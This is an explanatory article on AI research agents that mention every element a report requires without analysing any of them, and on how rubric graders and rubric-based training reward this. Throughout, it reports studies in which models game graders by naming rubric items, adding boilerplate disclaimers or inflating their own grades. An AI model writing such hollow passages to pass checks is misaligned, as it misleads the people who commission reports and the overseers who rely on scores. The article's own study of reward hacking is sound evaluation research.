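# Mentioning every required element without substance in AI-written reports

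## What does it mean to mention a required element without addressing it?

A required element is something that the person commissioning a report says it must contain, such as risks, limitations or alternatives. A bare mention names the element but adds nothing specific to the case and has no effect on the conclusion. For example, a writer may state that a building project "carries risks" without giving an example. A writer addresses an element by applying it to the case, giving reasons, and stating what follows for the conclusion.

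People wrote bare mentions long before AI did. The problem matters more now because of research agents, AI systems that search for sources, read them and write a long report on a question, often sold as "deep research". *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 research requests to three commercial agents. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's about 6,300 and Perplexity's about 1,800. Few people will weigh every argument in many reports that long. Checking them against a list of required elements is quicker, and another AI model can do it.

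Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a documentation page for the company's agent platform, describes how such a delegation works. The user writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria to be judged separately. After the agent writes a draft, an AI grader, which is a language model, judges the draft against each criterion. The grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it. It explains which criteria passed and which failed, and the agent revises. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, offers the same loop, and its documentation gives "a report that hits every required section" as an example of finished work.

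How much the loop catches depends on the criteria. Anthropic lists thin coverage of a topic among the typical first-draft faults that a grader should find. Yet in Anthropic's sample rubric for a spreadsheet that values a company, one line passes if a sensitivity analysis "is included". (A sensitivity analysis shows how far a result moves when an assumption changes.) A table with arbitrary ranges would pass. That line is a presence check, a yes-or-no criterion that passes if something appears in the text. Another line in the rubric requires profit margins to fit historical trends, or a justification if they don't, and nobody can meet that requirement without looking at the company's history.

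### How rubric grading works

The procedure is easiest to follow in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, which OpenAI released in 2025. AI companies report HealthBench scores when they publish new models. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grader's instructions in full. In a separate call for each criterion, the grader receives the conversation, including the answer being tested, and returns an explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion contains several conditions, all of them must hold, but the answer doesn't have to mention any of the examples listed after words like "such as" or "including". If a criterion concerns the side effects of iron tablets, such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, an answer that warns only of cramps still meets it.

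In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) list four criteria for one of these conversations, with the points their own medical assistant received. In this conversation, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor and has falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points on offer | Points received |
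|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| "Mentions fluid resuscitation" | +7 | +7 |
| "Recommends and provides specific dosing for factor replacement" | +8 | 0 |

The last two rows both concern treatment, but only the second requires a specific value. The assistant's answer told the clinician to initiate fluid resuscitation, which earns the full 7 points with or without a volume or rate. The answer also discussed the dosage of clotting factor but gave no value, so it received no points for that criterion. Its total on these four criteria is −3 out of a possible 25. A single conversation can score below zero because HealthBench limits only a model's average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1.

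Sharma and colleagues had experts write criteria for grading the longer reports that research agents produce. Each request has between 20 and 43 criteria, with weights from −5 to +5. One request is for an analysis of whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report gains 5 points if it identifies at least five areas of society, and 3 points if it highlights a policy or regulatory response in at least one of them. It loses 4 points for blanket statements without citations, especially about mental health.

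The paper also shows how three experts arrive at such wording by revising a draft in turn. The 3-point criterion starts out as "Did it mention government rules for the internet?" In the next draft, the report must bring up at least one law or government action. The final text adds examples, including a US law on children's online privacy. Each revision makes it clearer what the report has to mention, but none requires the report to consider whether any of these laws worked.

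To turn the verdicts into one number, Sharma and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria met and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the grader finds it satisfied, 0.5 if partially satisfied and 0 if not. In the paper's example, a report on social media names enough areas of society (+5), fails on regulation (0) and partly meets the penalty criterion for blanket statements (half of −4). It scores 3 points out of 8, or 0.375. If the grader can only answer yes or no, a partly satisfied criterion counts as not satisfied, so the penalty disappears and the same report scores 5 out of 8, or 0.625.

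A total of this kind is an additive score, so meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. According to *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), evaluators commonly weight all criteria equally, which makes a minor item count as much as an essential one. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 scholarly questions with about 7.5 criteria per question. Many of the criteria come from published survey papers, and an answer is scored by the proportion it satisfies. An answer's coverage is the share of required elements or criteria that a grader marks as met.

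Some criteria in these rubrics check more than whether an element is present. ResearchRubrics has a category for synthesis, which requires a report to connect information from several sources rather than just list facts. But a criterion about synthesis takes more thought to write than one about a topic, so someone who lists required elements in five minutes will mostly write down topics.

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This suits tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no such check. An AI grader scores the model's answers against a rubric, and the score serves as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal,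 Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, sampled 16 answers at a time from the model in training, and had a grader score them. They call the method "checklist-style supervision". Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which could include mentioning a required element without addressing it.

### One passage written three ways

Suppose that a town council asks a research agent whether the town should replace an ageing road bridge. The report must contain six elements: costs, alternatives, risks, stakeholders, limitations and a recommendation. The council turns each of them into a criterion on the pattern of "the report discusses risks" and hands the list to an AI grader. (The town, the bridge and all the figures are fictional.) The agent could write the passage on risks in one sentence:

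> Replacing the bridge also carries risks, which the council should take into account.

It could describe risks in general terms:

> Bridge projects involve several kinds of risk. Construction may run over budget or behind schedule, road closures can disrupt traffic and local businesses, and work near water may harm the river environment. Keeping an old bridge in service also has risks, as its condition may deteriorate. The council should manage these risks through careful planning, regular monitoring and early engagement with contractors.

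Or it could address them:

> The most serious risk is that floods will undermine the middle pier before a new bridge opens. They are washing gravel away from its base. Divers found 0.4 metres of the foundation exposed in 2020 and 1.0 metre in 2026, and the engineers' safe limit is 1.5 metres. At that rate the pier reaches the limit around 2031, though two surveys give only a rough rate and one large flood could bring the date forward. A new bridge could not open before 2032, so this report recommends laying rock around the pier next summer, for about £200,000, whatever the council decides about the bridge.

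The last passage identifies the risk that matters and gives its size and the evidence for it. It also changes the recommendation, because a council that had read only the other two versions might vote to replace the bridge and then wait six years while a pier is failing.

"The report discusses risks" passes all three. The criterion requires only that the report discuss risks and sets no minimum for what the discussion must contain. A strict examiner might refuse to call a single sentence a discussion, but graders' instructions give little support for that view. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a grading template with worked examples. In one, a nine-word answer about LED bulbs and idle devices meets the criterion "suggests practical ways to reduce electricity use", so brevity alone does not disqualify an answer. The council's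 wording is not unusual either. The same paper sorts the criteria of a large medical rubric collection by type, and its example of a criterion that checks for a topic is "The response discusses treatment options for X."

If the agent treats the other five elements the same way, a report made of six such sentences gets six out of six, the same score as a report with six worked-out analyses, which takes far more effort to write.

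The general version is still a bare mention by the definition above, even though it names some things that could go wrong. Every sentence in it would fit a report on any other bridge, and the recommendation would read the same without it. It is also not much shorter than the passage that addresses the risk, so a grader who judges by length will have trouble telling the two apart.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026) includes a score for this kind of text. It grades agents' reports for sales staff on a checklist of 173 questions, scoring each from 1 to 5. A score of 2, "Weak / Generic", goes to a report that mentions broad themes but lacks details specific to the customer, or does not say who is responsible and by when. With "customer" changed to "bridge", that description fits the general passage well. An answer must score at least 4 to count as detailed enough to act on. The paper calls its measure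 coverage, but it uses the word in a stricter sense than usual, because the score depends on how well a report answers each question.

An element can also be half addressed. A report could give both measurements of the pier and then stop. That would be more than a bare mention because it is specific to the case, but the council would have to work out for itself that a new bridge comes too late. A stated consequence does not have to change the recommendation. "The rust on the railings is cosmetic and does not affect the decision" deals with a minor risk in one line, provided that someone has inspected the railings.

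### How it differs from omission, error and padding

Presence checks are good at finding omitted elements. If the bridge report never refers to risks, it fails the check "the report discusses risks", and the agent learns what is missing. A report that only mentions risks, without addressing them, can still pass.

A factual error is different from an empty mention. Suppose the report says that the divers found 0.1 metres of exposed foundation when they found a whole metre. That statement is specific and relevant to the recommendation, but false. It also passes a presence check, but anyone with the survey can refute it. A fact check would not catch "Replacing the bridge also carries risks", because that is true of every bridge.

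Padding is text that a report could lose without losing content. It often appears alongside bare mentions, and the general passage about the bridge has plenty of both, but either can easily occur without the other. The one-sentence version has hardly any padding, while a report that gave the pier measurements three times would be padded but still address the risk. *CogGen* (2026), which presents a system for writing research reports, draws a related distinction in its grading instructions, which count a concise report with insightful analysis as deep but not a long one with only surface-level facts.

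The rating scales that evaluators use show how a bare mention can fall outside all of these categories. Besides grading with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had AI judges decide which of two answers was better without seeing the rubric. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, with separate scales for omission, error and padding. For completeness, an answer that misses nearly all key topics gets a 1, and one that covers roughly half of them gets a 4. The judges count false claims for factual correctness and mark down repetition and bloat for conciseness.

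A bridge report of six bare sentences would do well on all of these. It touches every topic, makes no false claim and wastes few words. A judge would have reason to withhold the top mark only for completeness, where that mark requires covering all relevant topics "thoroughly". Judges could also take the lack of substance into account in their overall score, but no separate rating measures it. Some newer benchmarks score depth separately. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) rates "Depth Quality" apart from instruction following, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports breadth and depth as two measures.

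### One text, several possible causes

The definition of a bare mention does not depend on intent. An agent might write one to get past a check it knows about, but the same sentence can have more ordinary causes.

The request may be vague. Sharma and colleagues classify research requests by how much they leave open. One of their examples is "Discuss the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare," which they note covers standard themes such as privacy and accuracy. An agent that answers with those themes has done roughly what the user asked. Similarly, if the council wrote only "include a section on risks", the general passage about budgets, closures and the river is a reasonable response, and much of the fault lies with the request.

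Or the model may have picked up a habit in training. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by appending boilerplate disclaimers. A model that was often rewarded for this might keep adding a paragraph of generic cautions without a reward, even when its sources include the divers' survey.

The agent may also know nothing specific, perhaps because the survey is not online and the search found only general guidance on bridge projects. This helps explain a bare mention but is a weak excuse for one, because the agent could still write that it found no survey of the foundations, that judging the old bridge's safety depends on one, and that the council should commission it before voting. That passage would show how the missing information affects this case, and it would change the recommendation.

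These causes call for different remedies, but a reader cannot tell them apart from the finished sentence alone. The council can find out more by changing one thing at a time. It could first ask which single risk would most affect the recommendation, and on what evidence. If the passage becomes specific, the original request was probably too vague. If it becomes specific only once the council also provides the divers' survey, the agent lacked the information. If it stays general after both changes, habit becomes the more likely explanation, although the agent may also have read the survey and failed to see what it meant for the bridge.

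## Why does a yes-or-no check reward listing over analysis?

Most systems that grade with rubrics still add up weighted verdicts, according to *ExecRubrics* (2026). Without penalties or partial credit, this additive score is the share of the total weight that the grader passes. A writer cannot be sure how the grader will rule, so the useful quantity is the expected score:

$$E[S] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

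The weights $w_i$ are as before, and $p_i$ is the probability that the grader passes criterion $i$. Three properties of this formula favour listing.

Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, prints part of a medical rubric for a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The full rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pains follow a car accident, which the patient has just said.

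Once the grader has accepted a passage on risks, nothing more the writer adds about risks can raise the score on that criterion. Before the grader decides, extra work can only make a pass more likely.

Finally, meeting an easy criterion can make up for missing a decisive one, because the formula adds up the terms without making any of them depend on another. Weights limit this only in part. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion. A rubric can also subtract points for faults, but only for those its author foresaw. In the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight was positive.

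### What a writer with 24 sentences would do

The council's bridge report has six required elements, each with one criterion of equal weight. Suppose a bare mention takes one sentence and passes with probability 0.7, while addressing an element takes eight sentences and passes with probability 0.95. A mention then adds 0.7 of a criterion on average for one sentence. Turning it into analysis adds 0.25 of a criterion over seven more sentences, or about 0.036 per sentence, which is roughly a twentieth of the rate for the mention.

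| Plan | Sentences | Expected criteria met | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address three elements, omit three | 24 | 2.85 | 47.5% |
| Mention all six | 6 | 4.20 | 70% |
| Mention four, address two | 20 | 4.70 | 78% |
| Address all six | 48 | 5.70 | 95% |

With 24 sentences, the writer would do best to mention four elements and address two. The remaining four sentences are too few for a third analysis. So the score does reward some analysis, but only after the writer has mentioned everything. The writer also earns no extra points for choosing the risks as one of the two elements to analyze. If costs and stakeholders are easier to write about, they get eight sentences each and the failing pier gets one. A writer who instead uses all 24 sentences on the three most important elements scores well below someone who writes only six bare sentences.

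The two probabilities are assumptions, but one experiment comes close to measuring them. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers from a model in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met a given criterion, leaving the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 82.0% and 69.8%, respectively, of the criteria each had passed in the intact answers. When the edit instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, they passed 93.1% and 95.0%. Both graders are small models, and the test covers only criteria they had already passed, so a stricter grader would probably pass fewer empty passages. Using GPT-4o-mini's figures in the example further reduces the incentive to analyse, to about 0.016 of a criterion per sentence.

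The ranking of the plans doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If addressed elements still pass 95% of the time, three full analyses score higher than the mixed plan only when the grader rejects more than about three quarters of bare mentions.

Giving the decisive element a larger weight raises the score for mentioning it as well as for analysing it. If risks counted triple, a sentence mentioning them would add 2.1 points, and the seven further sentences would add 0.75 in total, or about 0.107 each. The writer would analyse the risks before any other element, but only after mentioning every element. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a training run that tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. The resulting model scored 25.3 on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, compared with 26.0 for the model trained with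 the original weights and 54.1 for the untrained model.

A penalty for length can make things worse. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the adjustment that it applies to two versions of HealthBench:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score on a scale where 1 is full marks, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294 for one version and 0.0000784 for the other. If a sentence in the bridge report has 120 characters, turning a mention into analysis adds 840 characters and raises the expected score by 0.042. The penalty for those characters is 0.025 at the lower rate and 0.066 at the higher one, so at the higher rate the analysis lowers the total. A bare mention raises the expected score by 0.117, with a penalty of less than 0.01 at either rate. These rates are meant for health answers of a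 few thousand characters, and anyone grading long reports would choose a lower one. Still, any per-character penalty is larger for the longer way of meeting a criterion.

### Why the cheapest criteria are the rational target

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument about a model in training, but compares the difficulty of meeting each criterion rather than the sentences needed. In its example, an additive score with equal weights gives the same credit for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care as for reminding them to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model cannot do reliably, while earlier training on general text has already made the reminder easy to produce. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by targeting the easiest criteria.

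The paper cautions that its argument is about the objective and does not prove what an optimiser will find. Rubric training reinforces only the better-scoring answers among those the model happens to write, so a shortcut has to appear in one of them before training can make it more common. According to Fan and Yoon, if the grader wrongly passes an answer that lacks the required content, that answer can score as well as or better than one that has it, and training then reinforces the emptier text.

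The bridge example also differs from training because its writer has only 24 sentences and must choose between breadth and depth. A model with room for 10,000 words could mention every element and then analyse each one, and it would earn slightly more by doing so. The argument is therefore most convincing where space is short or where the model often fails at the analysis. For a capable model with plenty of room, it supports only the weaker prediction that the pressure towards analysis will be small once every element has been mentioned.

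Another condition is that the rubric contains criteria an answer can meet just by naming something. The paper's science rubrics include requirements that an answer can't meet this way, such as deriving a threshold energy. The paper tests its argument before any training by editing answers and recording how the reward changes. On medical rubrics, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward, but naming only the topic did not. The next section gives the measurements.

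### The same incentive without training

A score can also shape a report outside training. An agent can write towards a checklist in its prompt, and a user or program can generate several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* treats repeated revision and selection among drafts as established uses of rubrics.

The clearest experiment on revision, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. One copy of a model edited college application essays while another copy graded them and gave feedback. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style, each scored from 1 to 10. Each of 23 essays went through five rounds, under four settings that varied how many earlier drafts each copy could see. Human annotators also graded the essays with this rubric.

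When GPT-3.5 was both writer and grader, the grader's marks rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after one round or fell in later ones. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human marks for its later drafts rose. The gap between GPT-3.5's marks and the human marks was clear only when the writer and grader saw the same number of earlier drafts. Anthropic's separate context window for the grader is therefore a sensible precaution.

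This experiment is evidence that a writer and a grader can diverge from human judgement without any training. It is weaker evidence about bare mentions, because the grader used a ten-point scale and the texts were personal essays.

More recent work on visible criteria is more favourable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) gave models rubric criteria as guidance while they answered health questions and found this an effective alternative to rubrics written by people. The answers did not get longer, and in some settings they got shorter. The paper notes that shorter answers do not rule out shortcuts. A bare mention, for example, takes only a few words. A visible checklist can also remind an agent to include something it can analyse well but would have forgotten. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare reports written by agents that could see the checklist with reports by agents that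 could not, and count the bare mentions in each.

In the bridge example, suppose the council's agent writes one draft that analyzes three elements and omits the rest, and another that only mentions all six. If the grader's verdicts are independent, the list scores higher about 77% of the time, the drafts tie 17% of the time, and the analytical draft scores higher 6% of the time. A program that keeps the higher-scoring draft would usually discard the only one with any analysis.

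Choosing the report with the highest checklist score from a larger pool can lower quality, but whether it does depends on how the score relates to quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study what happens when someone draws *n* answers and keeps the one that ranks highest on an imperfect score. The winner is often an answer whose score is too high, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

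Two results suggest that mild selection on rubric scores is fairly harmless. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on another medical model, found that the best of several answers to a HealthBench question scored close to the average, so selecting the best one changes the score little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned a model on answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. It also learned from the general quality of those answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of selection, but it is evidence against the idea that any use of an additive score leads to lists.

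### Which merits of checklists survive

One advantage of checklists is their low cost. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had inexpensive models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade each other's answers, producing 3,456 grades. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders explained only 0.2%. With an explicit rubric, cheap models graded as reliably as far more expensive ones.

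Lin also found that nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. A council that asks an open question about a bridge has no official answer, and the criterion "the report discusses risks" gives the grader nothing to compare the text with. The desire to keep grading easy also influences which criteria people write. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics, advises leaving out subjective or complex criteria that a simple grader cannot judge reliably. This is reasonable for consistent grading, but a criterion on whether the analysis supports the recommendation may be among the first excluded. Presence checks take less effort partly because the grader doesn't have to judge that harder question.

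Checklist results are also easy to interpret. The council can see what to fix more easily from a failed criterion than from an overall mark of 6 out of 10. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable and less prone to over-optimisation than a single overall rating. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example where separate items clearly help. A user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, an AI judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. However, one of the two items covered whether the translation was accurate and complete, which is more than a presence check. A failed presence check still shows what is missing, but a pass on "the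 report discusses risks", though just as easy to read, gives the council almost no information about the quality of the discussion.

The same paper's main result compares checklists with reward models, which learn from examples of preferred answers to give each answer a single number. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pairs of answers ranked by checklist scores. It improved on all five benchmarks, while the two reward models helped on some and hurt on others. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the average share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with checklists and fell to 69.5% with the reward model Skywork.

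Three of the five benchmarks measure how well a model follows specific constraints, which is close to what a checklist rewards. On AlpacaEval, a more general test, Skywork raised the model's win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists were more dependable, but they did not do better on every benchmark.

Their checklists were also quite different from the council's. The judge marked each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such marks, so a fuller passage could score higher than a thin one. A language model was shown answers of varying quality and wrote the items from the ways they could fail. Checklists drawn from the instruction alone, as the council's was, did less well. They reached 72.8% on FollowBench and left the model slightly below its starting score on IFEval, which tests formatting and similar constraints. Gunjal and colleagues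 found something similar in medicine and science, where a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

Even with these better checklists, the model in early experiments sometimes produced a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which is a form of listing. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material. They define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item, but the training score is a weighted average, so strong marks on some items can still offset a failure on another. The advantage over reward models therefore holds for graded, case-specific checklists with a safeguard against overviews, and is not evidence for a list of topics with yes-or-no answers.

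The strongest remaining merit of a yes-or-no check is that it catches omissions. Most of the HealthBench failures of Cura 1T's base model were required points that the answer had left out, rather than faults that carried a penalty. After training aimed at those omissions, the score on one version of the benchmark rose from 0.503 to 0.634. In the bridge example, a writer who leaves out an element loses 0.7 of a criterion and can recover it with one sentence, so few writers would leave one out. The council then has at least a sentence on each of the six elements and can ask the agent to expand on any of them.

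## How much does a bare mention earn under real rubrics?

The council's six criteria all check whether a topic appears. Published rubrics vary more, so how many points a bare mention can earn depends on what their criteria require.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. The criteria cover 500 medical prompts and come from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that language models generated from reference answers. The researchers did the same for HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. The percentages below are shares of total weight. The last column applies the definition of a bare mention to each type and is not part of the audit.

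| Type of criterion | RubricHub | HealthBench | Example from RubricHub | Can a bare mention pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | 3.3% | 4.7% | "discusses treatment options for X" | Yes |
| Listing of entities | 17.9% | 12.6% | "Lists at least three symptoms of X" | Usually, if it names enough of them |
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 31.6% | "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" | No, the text must make the claim |
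| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" | Yes |
| Style | 11.3% | 8.6% | "uses clear, jargon-free language" | Yes, if it is clearly worded |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 7.8% | "contains no medically incorrect statements" | Yes, because it claims so little |
| Constraint | 5.0% | 14.7% | "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" | Yes, for the same reason |
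| Other | 1.1% | 1.4% | | |

The first five types reward an answer for containing something. Together they account for 90.2% of the weight in RubricHub and 76.1% in HealthBench, which subtracts points for many kinds of fault. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of listing in advance every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

However, presence covers more than bare mentions, and more than half of RubricHub's presence-based weight belongs to specific assertions. For example, "Pregnancy affects the blood" does not meet the criterion about plasma volume, because the answer has to state which of the two quantities rises more. An answer can still meet that criterion with one sentence copied from a textbook, without telling the patient what it means for her.

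A bare mention can usually cover topics, listings and disclaimers, which hold 29.6% of the weight in RubricHub and 35.9% in HealthBench. The share is higher in HealthBench, even though less of its weight is presence-based, because its share of disclaimers is more than twice RubricHub's. Both figures are rough and probably too high. The language model classified one HealthBench criterion as a listing, although the criterion requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions. Also, advice to see a doctor can be the most important part of an answer in an emergency.

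In the audit, a small untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already earned 35.0% of the RubricHub weight for topics, 28.0% for listings and 25.6% for disclaimers, and 29.2% of the total. Adding every missing topic, name and disclaimer, without any analysis, would have raised its score by about 21 points out of 100 if the grader accepted them all. Another 39 points were available for specific assertions, but earning those would have required correct facts.

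The council commissioned its report to find out the facts, so whoever writes the rubric won't know them yet, and most of the criteria they can write in advance belong in the first two rows of the table. Bare mentions would therefore probably earn more credit in a commissioned report than in these medical answers.

### Yes-or-no questions about whole reports

*DR. BENCH* (2025) is closer to the council's situation because it grades reports. Each of its 214 research tasks comes with two sets of questions. The first has 48 questions, which are the same for every report and worth 73 points in total. The second is specific to the task and worth 30 points. Each set makes up half of the quality score. GPT-4o judged every question separately, and people who checked about 35% of its scores agreed with 99.3% of those they checked.

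All 48 general questions are yes-or-no, and two of them cover elements on the council's list. A report gets 1 point if it acknowledges limitations or biases in its data, and "these figures may contain errors" would probably be enough. It gets 2 points for "actionable recommendations or future directions". The word "actionable" sets a higher bar, but the report can also pass by calling for further research.

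Four other questions are directly about depth: critical thinking or independent judgement, "breadth and depth of understanding", deep understanding of complex issues, and the author's "intellectual depth". Together they are worth 8 points, compared with 7 for the questions on formatting and consistent style. A bare mention should fail all four, but they apply to the report as a whole, so the bridge report might pass each one with a thorough analysis of costs and still cover the failing pier in one sentence.

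Verdicts on such questions are also less reliable. *Autorubric* (2026) graded reports on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria. Graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that call for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing or depth. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that some AI graders of research reports mistook surface organisation for depth.

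The task-specific questions in DR. BENCH vary widely in how much detail they require. For a report on adopting a stray cat, 22 of the 30 questions use the word "mention". One is whether the report mentions the long-term financial costs of owning a cat, and "A cat also costs money in the long run" would pass. Another requires the report to include a first veterinary examination within 3 to 7 days that covers the cat's earlier records, a physical check, parasites, tests for two viruses where appropriate, and a vaccination plan with boosters. Each of these questions is worth 1 point.

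A second task is to write a report that analyses the Paris Agreement, compares the commitments of rich and poor countries, and evaluates the agreement's effect on the shift to renewable energy. All 25 rubric questions ask whether the report states or describes something. A report earns 2 points for placing the 2015 conference in Le Bourget, a suburb of Paris, and 1 point for stating that developed countries must provide finance and technology. Most of the questions require specific assertions, so "the agreement has several mechanisms" would earn nothing. But a well-informed list of facts could get full marks without the evaluation the user requested.

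Yes-or-no questions can require more than a mention, as they do in a third task, on international cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of its 14 questions use verbs such as "analyze", "compare" and "evaluate", and each is worth 2 or 3 points. One is whether the report evaluates how rivalries between states influenced funding for the World Health Organization. A report that only mentions this influence fails that question, provided that the grader requires an actual evaluation.

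DR. BENCH also rewards mentions in the most literal way, by counting words. Experts choose five keywords for each task. For the cat they are "vet", "deworming", "vaccine", "microchip" and "quarantine". A keyword earns more credit the more often it appears, up to an expected number, and a language model's rating of its relevance scales the credit. The benchmark then multiplies the quality score by a factor for topical focus:

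$$F = 1 - 0.7\,D_{\text{missing}} - 0.3\,D_{\text{off-topic}}$$

Here $D_{\text{missing}}$ is the share of keyword credit that the report did not earn, and $D_{\text{off-topic}}$ measures the use of five other words that suggest the report is off topic. If a report lacks one of the five keywords, adding it often enough raises $F$ by up to 0.14. The top-ranked agent averaged 0.52 on this factor, so one more keyword could raise the final score of a report at that level by about a quarter. The paper uses the expected number of mentions to rule out words that appear by accident, but a writer can reach that number by repeating the word.

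### What happens when someone inserts a mention

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used an editing test to measure directly how much a mention adds to an additive score. The researchers edited a small untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways, each imitating something that models do after training. They scored the answers with the same grader they used for training, using medical rubrics from RubricHub.

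| Edit to the answer | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a high-risk test that the case does not justify | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase is a control that should not change the score, so differences of about one point mean little. The gain from naming an item is much larger, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.7 points. Each rubric has about 30 criteria, so a criterion of average weight is worth a little over 3 points, and naming an item earned about as much as meeting two more criteria.

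Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by less than a point, or by 2 points if the paraphrase is the baseline. The recommendation may meet only a few of the 30 criteria, or the grader may have given credit because the rest of the answer still implied it. In either case, if the effects of deleting the recommendation and naming an item are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains the item's name scores about 6 points higher.

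The audit may explain why the result for topics seems to contradict the bridge example, where a sentence that only names the topic passes. In RubricHub, criteria that check for a topic carry only about 3% of the weight, and an answer about neck pain has probably named most of the relevant topics already, so mentioning another can add little to the score. The experiment does not show that a grader would reject a bare mention when a criterion requires only a mention, as all of the council's criteria do.

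The two weak passages about the bridge also differ in this way. The one-sentence version names only the topic, while the general version names several concrete risks. Both pass the council's criterion, but the general version would probably score higher under a rubric like the medical ones.

### Why naming paid in medicine but not in science

The researchers repeated two of the edits on 300 prompts in each of three other domains. Besides naming an item, they added correct, relevant material that no criterion had requested, labeled "substance" in the table.

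| Domain | Change from naming an item | Change from adding substance | Naming as a share of substance | Naming edits with no effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7%, not detectable | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8%, not detectable | 195 of 300 |

The paper attributes the science result to the wording of the criteria. An answer that only names a threshold energy (the lowest energy at which a particle reaction can happen) does not meet the requirement to derive it. In about two thirds of the science cases, naming an item did not change the score.

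The edits also produced no detectable average gain in writing. Of the 300 edits, 229 changed the score, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Inserting a name could therefore raise or lower a writing score, whereas it would usually leave a science score unchanged.

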